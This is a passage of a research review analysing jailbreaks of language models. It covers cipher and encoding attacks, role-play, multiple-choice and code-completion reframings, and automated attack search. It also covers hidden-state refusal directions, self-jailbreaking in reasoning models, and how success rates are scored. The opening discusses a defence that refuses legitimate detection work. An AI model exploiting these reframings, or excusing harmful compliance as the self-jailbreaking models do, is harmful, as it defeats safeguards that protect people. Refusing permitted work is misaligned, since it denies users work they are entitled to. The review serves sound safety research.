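SafeRedirect's main drawback is that it blocks legitimate work. It instructs the model to fail any testing or detection job that needs harmful examples, regardless of who wants them or why, so a company building a hate-speech filter would get a refusal and a broken test. The instruction might also lead the model to abandon similar jobs that need no harmful examples. Pan, Wu and Yao say that a defence should leave harmless work undisturbed, but they report no test of whether theirs does. Wu and colleagues considered a gentler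 option, having the model fill the gap with harmless substitutes, but found that these usually fail the job's own checks.

The SafeRedirect tests covered only jobs that arrived in a single message, so they do not show whether the instruction would work over an agent's longer tasks. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the general safety reminder cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate to 23% when the job came in one prompt, but the rate with the reminder was 92% when the model worked as an agent.

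## Why look at the edge of what a model recognises as unsafe?

There are far more kinds of task than a red-teamer has time to try on the bread assistant. Some are so close to a direct question that the assistant will almost certainly refuse, and others are so strange that it can't do them. A simple formula shows why safety failures should be most common between these extremes.

### Ability and recognition

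Let d be the distance between a request and the examples in a model's safety training. Let u(d) be the chance that the model can do the task at that distance, and r(d) the chance that, if it can, it recognises the request as unsafe. Assume for now that a model always refuses what it recognises as unsafe. A jailbreak then happens when the model is able to do the task and misses the danger:

chance of a jailbreak = u(d) × (1 − r(d))

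Both u and r tend to fall as requests become less familiar. Under mismatched generalisation, r falls sooner because safety training covers fewer kinds of request. The table gives invented numbers for four ways of asking the bread assistant for a recipe.

| Request | Ability u | Recognition r | Chance of a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Slightly unfamiliar task | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
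| Very unfamiliar task | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Barely intelligible task | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Between the direct question and the slightly unfamiliar task, the chance that the model misses the danger rises from 1% to 60%, while its ability drops by less than a tenth. At the very unfamiliar task, the chance of missing the danger rises to about 90%, but ability has fallen by 44%, so jailbreaks become less likely. Jailbreaks are therefore most likely at the edge of what the model recognises as unsafe, where it often misses the danger but keeps most of its ability.

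If recognition kept pace with ability, there would be no such peak. A bread assistant that recognised 99% of the bread requests it could carry out, in every kind of task, would never have more than a 1% chance of being jailbroken. This is how the formula expresses the safety-capability parity that Wei and colleagues called for.

To estimate u and r separately, red-teamers need harmless requests in the same form, such as the soup task described earlier. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) compared how four open-weight models responded to harmful and harmless requests on neighbouring subjects. In plain text, the models differed clearly on the harmful requests and little on the harmless ones. Encoding the requests reversed this pattern. A test with only harmful encoded requests would therefore have made the models look about equally safe and missed how differently they handled harmless ones.

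### Do jailbreaks peak at middling difficulty?

In the 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues, the model's ability was sometimes the limit. When they wrote the 32 test requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher, 62% of GPT-4's outcomes were unclear, mostly because it failed to understand the requests. It refused 22% and complied with 16%.

If every unclear outcome is a failure of ability, GPT-4 complied with about 42% of the cipher requests it understood. That is not far from its 34% for Base64, where none of its outcomes were unclear. The cipher succeeded less often mainly because GPT-4 seldom understood it. GPT-3.5 Turbo also seldom understood Base64, with 91% of its outcomes unclear and only 3% compliant. These are rough estimates, since one request in 32 changes a result by three percentage points.

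*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found a similar pattern when it asked models to write their answers in a cipher. Among requests that the models understood, those asking for a cipher succeeded almost twice as often as those that didn't. The difference disappeared when the count included requests that the models had failed to understand, because the cipher had reduced the models' ability as well as their recognition of unsafe requests.

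*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) is the closest test of the whole curve. It taught models invented codes and varied the codes' difficulty. With the easiest codes, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini usually refused. As the codes became harder, refusals fell to zero and the success rate rose. Even harder codes made the responses incoherent or unhelpful, and the success rate dropped to zero. The Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families all had such a peak, but the success rate for Gemini models kept rising as the codes became easier. The formula fits Gemini only if those models seldom recognised even lightly encoded requests as unsafe.

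More recent findings are broadly similar. In *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025), attacks on reasoning models became less successful once the requests were too complex for the models to follow. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that each model refuses requests below its own threshold of difficulty. All of these studies changed how a request was written but not the kind of task it set, so they support the idea only indirectly for task reframing. Researchers can't make a translation task slightly less familiar in the way they can make a code slightly harder.

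Huang, Li and Tang also propose another reason for the fall in refusals, computational overload. Decoding a request, answering it and judging whether it is safe all draw on the model's limited capacity, so a difficult code leaves less for the safety judgement. On this account, difficulty weakens recognition, and unfamiliarity may not matter. The two explanations differ on tasks that are unfamiliar but easy. Overload can't explain why putting questions in the past tense defeated many refusals, because the past tense is no harder to read than the present. It may still contribute when the task is demanding.

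*Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested five models on requests rewritten in unusual scripts, such as Arabic in Latin letters and numerals. The models refused 82% to 100% of harmful requests in the usual script and 6% to 88% of the same requests after rewriting. They could often recover the original text when asked, so an inability to read the requests does not explain the drop in refusals.

In the Arabic results, some models could not decode the text correctly. They misread a harmful word as a harmless phrase and answered the harmless version. Specific harmful content appeared in at most 2% of those responses. A falling refusal rate is therefore not enough to show that jailbreaks are becoming more common.

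### Looking for the boundary directly

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tried to observe when a model stops recognising a request as harmful. In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings*, they plotted the internal activity of Llama 2 7B in response to different prompts. Plain harmful and harmless questions formed separate clusters. A harmful question reworded once in obscure language usually stayed near the other harmful questions. Heavily altered prompts lay well outside that cluster, and those that were also obscure lay furthest away.

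This fits the idea that a model stops recognising a request as unsafe only when the request is changed a lot. But the researchers plotted obscure, heavily altered prompts only if they had already worked as jailbreaks, so the plot can't show whether unsuccessful prompts lay just as far away. Heavily altered prompts also contain a lot of extra text, which could move them on the plot regardless of their meaning. And a two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in a model's internal activity.

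In *Playing the Fool*, Jeong, Bae and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with images. They asked GPT-4 and its image-reading version GPT-4V to judge whether inputs were malicious, and found that the models were less certain about unusual ones. They then blended a picture of a harmful object with a harmless picture in different proportions. GPT-4V usually refused when given the harmful picture alone, but when given a blend it refused much less often and gave more harmful responses. Once the harmless picture had completely replaced the harmful one, the attack's success rate fell again.

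That final drop looks like the far side of the curve, but it happened because the harmful object was no longer in the picture, so a helpful response didn't answer the original request. GPT-4V could still do the task. The formula applies only while the content sought stays the same. In the bread example, a recipe altered so much that it describes soup no longer tests whether the assistant protects bread recipes.

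### Why the edge moves outward

Each new ability that safety training doesn't cover creates another way to jailbreak a model, as GPT-4's ability to read Base64 did. In 2023, Wei and colleagues expected more such jailbreaks, remarking that GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow the letter-substitution cipher but GPT-5 might.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, and measured how much accuracy five Claude models lost. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, while Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost 7.7% when it used its maximum amount of reasoning. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and in transcripts, Opus 4.5 decoded some that Haiku 4.5 could not.

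Averaged over the models, the loss was also larger on the questions that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on those that needed the least (12.0%). A bread assistant working in an awkward format might therefore still give the right oven temperature but fail to explain why a loaf had collapsed. The experiment provides little evidence about whether models recognise unsafe requests, because it measured how well they answered, not how often they refused.

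The next table shows how greater ability could change the invented example. Suppose a new version of the assistant can do the four tasks with probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.40. The middle column keeps recognition as it was, and the last column assumes the developer has also raised it to 0.99, 0.97, 0.50 and 0.10.

| Request | Original model | More ability, same recognition | More ability, better recognition |
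|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Slightly unfamiliar task | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Very unfamiliar task | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Barely intelligible task | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

With recognition unchanged, the peak success rate moves to the very unfamiliar task and rises to 81%. With better recognition, the slightly unfamiliar task almost stops working, but the very unfamiliar task works exactly as often as it did on the original model, because the gain in ability cancels the gain in recognition. A developer who only replayed old jailbreaks might wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

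Huang, Li and Tang found some support for this in 2024. Within a model family, the more capable model had a higher peak success rate. It also kept more of its general knowledge at that peak, so its harmful responses could be more useful to an attacker.

Greater ability can also help a model notice danger. The most successful role-play attack in the 2023 tests worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but 75% to the more capable GPT-4. OpenAI had also given GPT-4 more safety training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from ability.

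### Rewording a question or trying a new task

Red-teamers can spend a limited budget on rewording requests in a form the model already refuses, or on trying new task shapes. Suppose that one in 100 rewordings of the sourdough question gets a recipe. Suppose also that one in ten new task shapes falls outside the assistant's safety training, and that requests work half the time in those shapes and one time in 100 in the others. These numbers are also invented.

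A hundred rewordings would produce about one success. A hundred tries divided equally among ten new shapes would produce about six, five of them from the single shape that safety training had missed. New shapes take longer to test, because the red-teamer has to design each task and check that the assistant can do it with a harmless subject such as soup. With these numbers, new shapes would still produce more successes per hour unless each try took more than about six times as long as a rewording.

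Some real experiments suggest the same conclusion, though they can't provide exact figures for this comparison. When Jeong and colleagues made ordinary changes to images, such as rotating them or adding visual noise, GPT-4V gave harmful responses only slightly more often than it did to the originals. Blended images drew harmful responses much more often. The researchers suggest that GPT-4V's safety training was fairly solid for the ordinary changes and inadequate for the blends. They inferred this from the results, so their explanation may be circular in the way described earlier. Claude v1.3's resistance to role-play is a better example because it largely avoids that problem.

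Rewording eventually works if a program can make enough attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found at least one successful variation for most of its 400 harmful requests when it allowed about 10,000 tries. It tested medium-sized open-weight models, so results for the strongest commercial models may differ. A success after thousands of tries is also of little use to the developer, since the same wording may fail the next time.

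What a developer learns from a failure matters more than the number of failures. An odd phrasing of the sourdough question that gets a recipe shows the developer one phrase missing from the safety training. If the assistant restores the order of a jumbled recipe for sourdough, rye and focaccia, the developer has found a missing category of task and can write safety examples for it, as in the retraining experiment on the past tense.

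One task shape may also expose many subjects. An assistant that fails to recognise a bread recipe in a sorting task may fail to recognise other restricted material there too. This should be tested on more subjects rather than assumed, because Gemini 3 Pro's results on user-supplied text varied greatly by subject.

### Distance has no agreed measure

The formula treats distance as a single number, so it again raises the problem of how to measure distance. The studies above did this in different ways, using the difficulty of a code, the position of a prompt in a plot of internal activity, or the model's own uncertainty. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text, is another candidate. Zhu and colleagues tested it as a measure of a jailbreak's complexity, but once they had accounted for the number of tokens a jailbreak added, perplexity barely improved their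 predictions of how much ability the model would lose.

The number of added tokens predicted lost ability well, with a correlation of 0.69, but it isn't a general measure of distance from the safety data. Adding three paragraphs about a grandmother's kitchen to a question about bread makes the prompt longer without changing the task. A request to fill in one blank in a recipe is short, but it may be much less like anything in that data.

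Even a perfect measure of distance would not fully predict which requests a model refuses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models to find out how much refusal depends on chance. They used 25 collections of pretraining text, with three separate pretraining runs for each, and gave all the models the same safety training. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every pair of models, they then compared how often each model failed to refuse each prompt.

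| What the two models shared | Correlation between their failures |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining text, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

If two models learned from the same text and safety examples, any given prompt is equally far from the training data of both. Yet the prompts that defeated such models differed noticeably. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on a model from another run in only 27% of pairs. The figure was 67% for models from the same run that differed only in the order of examples in later training.

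The correlation of 0.811 is still high, which means that much of what makes a prompt effective carries over from one run to another. The choice of pretraining text also strongly affected how often a model failed overall. The largest models had only a billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the experiment at the scale of a commercial model. If the result holds at that scale, a developer that retrains a model from scratch will have to look again for the edge of what the model recognises as unsafe, even if the data haven't changed.

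### What automated search has changed

By late 2026, programs can find jailbreaks and related attacks faster and more cheaply than people can. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, using about as much computing power as one of its largest recent reinforcement-learning runs. The model specialises mainly in prompt injection. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, which differed from its training scenarios, it found more successful attacks on GPT-5.1 than human red-teamers had. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red succeeded against the new model in less than 4% of attempts in a rerun of the exercise.

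Smaller groups can now search for jailbreaks too. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, trained a small model to find jailbreaks of two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. A training run cost about $50 for one harmful subject and $200 for several. Models trained on eight subjects also succeeded on 39 new ones. With the two more reliable training methods, the average success rate per attempt on the new subjects was between 44% and 63%.

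This is some evidence that a way of asking can work across subjects. However, all 47 subjects concerned making dangerous or illegal substances, so it doesn't show that the searchers could move from chemistry to, say, fraud. The searchers also wrote new prompts for each subject instead of reusing one task shape. Both methods needed a modified copy of the model under attack, and outsiders can't make such a copy of a closed commercial model.

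A search that needs fewer resources won't necessarily find more varied attacks. Burzyński and colleagues read prompts from independent training runs and found similar strategies, often based on familiar kinds of role-play. Rewarding only success creates little incentive to explore other methods once one works. Early versions of GPT-Red, trained against a single model, also converged on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many different models made the attacks more varied, but Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red has not explored.

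The designer's choices also limit what a search can find. In the part of GPT-Red's training that dealt with harmful requests, OpenAI rejected any attack that already contained the forbidden content and asked only for a superficial change, such as a translation. Its reasoning was the same as for its rule on user-supplied content. A program that got the bread assistant to translate a Welsh recipe would get no reward, so training would steer it toward other attacks. A developer would have to test separately how its model handles translation.

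## Does the model fail to see the harm, or see it and carry on?

Some agents in the experiments on internal safety collapse noted the harm in a programming job and finished it anyway, whereas the formula for the edge of recognition assumed that a model refuses everything it recognises as unsafe. A reframed task could therefore avoid a refusal in two ways. The unfamiliar form of the task may hide the harm, so that the bread assistant sorts the jumbled lines of a recipe without recognising that they describe bread. Or the assistant may recognise the bread, but its tendency to finish the task outweighs its training to refuse.

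These two accounts correspond only loosely to mismatched generalisation and competing objectives. For example, safety training could leave a model able to recognise harm in any task but inclined to refuse only when somebody asks a question. The model would recognise the harm, but its failure to refuse would still come from a gap in the training's coverage.

### What each account predicts

Researchers can look for evidence in a model's internal activity, the reasoning some models write before they answer, and the verdict a model gives when asked whether a request is harmful.

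| Evidence | If the task hides the harm | If the model registers the harm and carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | The request resembles a harmless one | The harm signal stays strong and the refusal signal is weak |
| Written reasoning | It doesn't mention any risk | It mentions the risk, then justifies going ahead |
| Verdict before starting | The model calls the request harmless and does the task | The model calls it harmful, and may do the task anyway |

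The last test can change the behaviour it is meant to explain. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped translating most hateful passages once Chu and colleagues told it to check them first. So a correct verdict shows that a model can recognise the harm in a request, but not that it did so while working on the task.

### What a linear direction is

For every token in a prompt, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called the token's hidden state at that layer. A hidden state is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A linear direction is a straight line through that space along which some property, such as harmfulness, increases.

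The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. For the bread assistant, a researcher would run many bread requests and many soup requests, record the hidden state h at the same layer and token position each time, and calculate

r = (average h for bread requests) − (average h for soup requests)

The researcher can then compare the hidden state of a new request with r, often by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A high reading shows only a correlation. To find out whether the direction affects the model's behaviour, researchers alter the hidden states while the model is running. If r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, they can erase the direction or add it:

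erase: h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

add: h′ = h + r

If the assistant stops refusing bread requests when the researcher erases r, and starts refusing soup requests when the researcher adds r, then r influences refusal.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They calculated candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, chose the most effective one for each model, and tested it on 100 new instructions of each kind. Erasing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With it added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

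*Minionese* (2026) summarises later work that found whole families of directions that can control refusal, rather than a single one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them distinct. Safety refusals, for example, resembled one another more than they resembled refusals due to a lack of ability. Steering a model along any of these directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

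### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Chat models refuse most harmful instructions, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions could represent either harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the two by comparing hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the formatting tokens that chat software adds to the end of the prompt.

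When a model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its hidden state at the end of the instruction was close to those for harmful requests it refused. A few tokens later, it was closer to those for harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The models therefore seemed to represent harmfulness at the first position and refusal at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

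Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm. A model answered "No" for a request about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it unchanged.

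*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* then examines several kinds of jailbreak. The refusal signal was weak overall, but the harmfulness signal remained strong for some kinds, as the second account predicts. A longer write-up of the paper acknowledges that the clusters could also mean that the later position represents harmfulness too, and that the model has misjudged the request. The cake test is better evidence against this interpretation than the clusters are.

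*harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that linear directions can pick up superficial features of wording or structure instead of meaning. If task reframing turns a request into a half-finished table, a direction calculated from ordinary questions might therefore give a low reading because of the table's format, even if the model internally represents what the table is about.

### Hidden states when the form changes

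*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares different forms of jailbreak most directly. It examined successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that used persona prompts, requests reworded by another model, or the code-completion tasks from *CodeAttack*. It measured the harm and refusal signals before the response began and again over the first 32 tokens of the response. The table describes the results for Llama in a late layer. Qwen showed similar patterns.

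| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Reworded request | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Code completion | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

The persona prompts fit the account in which the model detects the harm and complies anyway, while the code tasks fit the one in which it fails to detect the harm. The reworded requests are hard to explain with either account, because the models complied even though the refusal signal was present. That signal may not be enough to cause a refusal. Rewording can also make a request milder, in which case a weaker harm signal would be correct.

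Chua and colleagues conclude that models recognise harmful content while producing it, even when they missed the harm in the prompt. However, they found the harm direction for responses by comparing harmful responses with harmless ones, so almost any harmful text might score high on it. The signal may reflect the text's topic rather than a judgement that the text is wrong. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that dangerous concepts can be readable in small models' hidden states even while the models refuse. For example, the word "phishing" was readable in the hidden states of a model that was declining to help with phishing.

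*HARC* plotted only successful jailbreaks. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) also looked at cases in which the model still refused. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and gave both to four open models, with and without a role-play. Depending on the model and the test set, the models refused 41% to 99% of the plain harmful requests and, on average, 0% to 10% of the same requests in role-play.

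To see what happened to the harm signal, the researchers calculated the average difference between harmful and harmless requests when asked plainly (r) and in role-play (w). The share of the original signal that survived is

share retained = (w · r) / (r · r)

The closer the share is to 1, the more of the signal remained under role-play. In the later layers of three models, when role-play had overturned a refusal, the share was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the response. When the model still refused, the share at the start of the response was 0.26 to 0.30. The harm therefore registered at the request, but little of the signal reached the start of the response.

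This looks like strong support for the second account, but the model may also have revised its assessment after the request, during the rest of the role-play. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden states at the request, where the signal is strong, can't reflect a revision prompted by later text.

At the best settings, restoring the lost signal at the start of the response brought back refusals in every case. But the researchers had calculated this correction from the same requests they tested it on. Related edits also raised the refusal rate on the harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points for Llama and 87.4 for Gemma. Some edits may therefore have made the models more likely to refuse in general, without restoring a specific judgement about harm.

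Role-play leaves the task largely unchanged, whereas turning a question into a multiple-choice item means the model has to select an answer instead of writing one. The bread assistant might refuse to say how hot the oven should be but choose correctly from four temperatures. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested this change on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with questions from a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge. When Llama had to write an answer, it refused some of the questions in most of its attempts. When given options, it almost never refused those questions, and it chose the right option about as often as it did for questions it never refused.

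In Llama, the harmful questions had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of about 0.11 to 0.12 in their written-answer versions and about 0.035 in their multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 for harmless questions. The instruction about the form of the answer mattered more than the options themselves. Adding it cut the probability that Llama would begin with a refusal from about 50% to 5%, which suggests that the demands of the task suppressed the refusal.

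Epifantsev and colleagues also switched off the ten attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to choosing a letter. This raised the probability of a refusal from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off random heads had little effect. But the increase was small and didn't appear in Qwen. They measured refusal rather than harmfulness, so their results can't show whether Llama failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. Choosing a letter from the user's own list also reveals less than writing an explanation, so a model could reasonably treat the two requests differently.

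### Models that argue themselves into complying

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so people can sometimes see how a model handled a risk. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Developers had trained these models further on mathematics, code or similar reasoning problems, without any harmful examples. The models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests before that training, and to 60–95% afterwards.

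The users' requests contained no disguise or reframing. The models supplied an excuse themselves, for example by assuming that somebody asking how to steal card details was a security professional testing defences. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It occurred in 20% to 60% of the unsafe cases, depending on the model, so something else caused much of the loss of safety. When asked whether the requests were safe, the models correctly called 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

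Yong and Bach then measured compliance and perceived harmfulness using directions in the hidden states of s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model. Across 102 hand-labelled cases, the compliance score rose by an average of 3.1 after the self-jailbreaking sentence, and the perceived harmfulness score fell by an average of 2.9. When they had the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, the scores barely moved. Pushing the hidden states back towards perceived harmfulness also made the model refuse more often. The two accounts may therefore describe different moments in a single response, with the model detecting the harm at first and then losing that signal as it reasons.

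Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar analysis to 2,000 prompts that include jailbreak attempts in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They tested several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and three sizes of Qwen3, and checked whether the reasoning before each unsafe response identified a risk. It did so in nearly 80% of unsafe responses overall and in 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1.

Mao and colleagues defined self-jailbreaking more broadly than Yong and Bach did, which helps explain why these percentages are much higher. In 57% to 59% of the cases they labelled self-jailbreaking, the model reasoned that a warning would make its answer acceptable. Excuses about the user's intentions accounted for 37% to 41%. If the warning cases are excluded, about a third of all unsafe responses would count as self-jailbreaking, which is within Yong and Bach's range.

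Written reasoning is also uncertain evidence of what caused an answer. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 examples of safety reasoning added to its 1,000 science and mathematics examples. The new version refused more than 95% of requests on their safety tests, but about 37% of its safe responses still followed reasoning that contained a self-jailbreaking sentence. Since the model could write this kind of excuse and then refuse, an excuse that comes before a harmful answer doesn't prove that it caused the answer. Reasoning that never mentions a risk doesn't prove that the model missed it either, because a model may register something without writing it down.

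### Which account fits which task?

For role-play, the evidence favours the view that the model detects the harm and carries on. *HARC* and *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* used different prompts and measurements, but both found a strong harm signal at the request and a weak refusal signal before the response.

Code is harder to classify because it covers two situations. In the code-completion attack, the form of the program obscures the request, and the weak signals suggest that small models miss the harm. Internal safety collapse fits better with models seeing the harm and carrying on, because their reasoning sometimes acknowledged it.

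Translating hateful text falls between the two explanations, since the models could identify the harm when told to check for it. Neither explanation may be needed for OpenAI's models, because the company permits many translations of user-supplied text. For multiple choice, the question remains open until someone measures the harm signal as well as the refusal signal. None of these hidden-state studies tested requests to repair faulty instructions or complete a half-finished document.

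The classification may also depend on model size. Most of these measurements come from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and outsiders can't inspect the hidden states of closed commercial models. A stronger model might recognise a harmful request in a program where an 8-billion-parameter model misses it. If the stronger model still completed the program, code completion would be a case of seeing the harm and carrying on rather than failing to see it.

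### Why the difference matters for repair

If a model detects the harm but complies anyway, a developer can try to strengthen the link between detecting harm and refusing. *HARC* does this by training the model to activate its harm and refusal signals together. Chua and colleagues compared it with ordinary refusal training on the same examples. The table shows attack success rates on JailbreakBench.

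| Model and attack | Original model | Refusal training | *HARC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fictional scenario | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama, reworded request | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Llama, code completion | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Qwen, fictional scenario | 63.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen, reworded request | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, code completion | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |

Both methods worked well except on code completion. Ordinary refusal training made the models more vulnerable there, and *HARC* did poorly because it can only strengthen a signal that is already present, and the code prompts produced hardly any. *HARC* reduced over-refusal on one of two tests for Llama and on both for Qwen, whereas refusal training increased it on both tests for both models. The comparison used one training run of each method. To handle attacks like the code task, Chua and colleagues suggest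 including such prompts when calculating the directions, but haven't tested this.

A small amount of safety reasoning data seems to repair self-jailbreaking when requests are direct, but less completely when an attacker has reworded them. Yong and Bach took their 50 examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000. Mao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on STAR-1 and tested it on scales of 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Its score fell from 12.3 to 0.8 on one test of direct requests and from 80.4 to 35.4 on reworded ones, but its average on reasoning tests dropped from 85.8 to 77.0. Their own method, which corrects the specific steps where the reasoning goes wrong, reduced the score on reworded requests to 17.1 and kept the reasoning average at 84.9. It used 15,000 harmful queries, compared with the 1,000 examples in STAR-1.

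A developer who finds that the bread assistant gives away recipes in a sorting task could first ask it whether the jumbled text is about bread. If the assistant can't tell, it needs examples of bread in that kind of task. If it can, training it to check for bread and act on the result will probably help more than giving it more examples of recognising bread.

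## How far can reported success rates be trusted?

Studies of reframed tasks have used different tests of success. Chu and colleagues counted the responses that OpenAI's Moderation API flagged as harmful, Jan and colleagues had GPT-4o record whether the model had answered or refused, and Wei and colleagues labelled responses by hand. The same responses can have very different success rates depending on the test.

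### Ways to score a response

The cheapest way to measure whether jailbreaks succeed is to search for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count every response without one as a success. Researchers can also use a judge model, either a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model given written instructions. Human raters are slower and cost more, so researchers mostly use them to check the automated methods.

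Suppose a red-teamer turns 100 bread requests into a new kind of task. The table uses invented numbers to show how three methods might score the responses.

| What the assistant produced | Responses | Refusal phrases | Judge model | Human baker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain refusal | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The question again, in other words | 50 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| General remarks about dough | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
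| A recipe that would fail | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A usable recipe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Success rate | | 80% | 25% | 4% |

Human raters need a definition of success too. The baker counts only recipes that would produce a loaf, but a rater checking whether the assistant tried to give a recipe would count ten.

An attack's reported success rate can depend heavily on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. It ranked first of the eight on the first two measures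 and last on the third. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, probably because Vicuna took translation to be the task.

For an attack based on a fictional scenario, the classifier counted no successes, while the language model put the success rate at 37.3%, so the classifier was not consistently more lenient. Nobody had labelled these responses independently, so the study can't show which was closer to the truth.

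### How a judge's errors distort the rate

Let α be the true success rate. The rate that a judge reports will on average be

reported rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

The true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of failures that it accepts. In the invented table, the judge model accepts all four usable recipes and 21 of the 96 failures, so the reported success rate is 25% when the true rate is 4%.

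Even a much better judge can inflate the success rate when real successes are rare. If it accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures, a true rate of 2% is reported as 6.7% (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98), and almost three-quarters of the reported successes are false.

Researchers who have measured both error rates can solve the equation for α, but those rates may differ between models or attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge reports 60% for one model and 46% for the other because it makes a different mix of errors on each.

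Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured such errors against human ratings. Five people rated 1,361 responses to 60 harmful requests, altered by 17 jailbreak methods, on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases gave scores 0.48 too high on average and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. The Moderation API's scores were 0.16 too low. It looks for harmful language, so it can miss dangerous instructions in neutral wording. It probably works better on the offensive passages that Chu and colleagues used than it would on technical material.

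The StrongREJECT judge scores a response as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings also run from 0 to 1. Its average error in either direction was close to zero. The language model in the study by Nguyen and colleagues followed the same scoring instructions, but it was not the model that Souly and colleagues had tested, and nobody had checked its accuracy.

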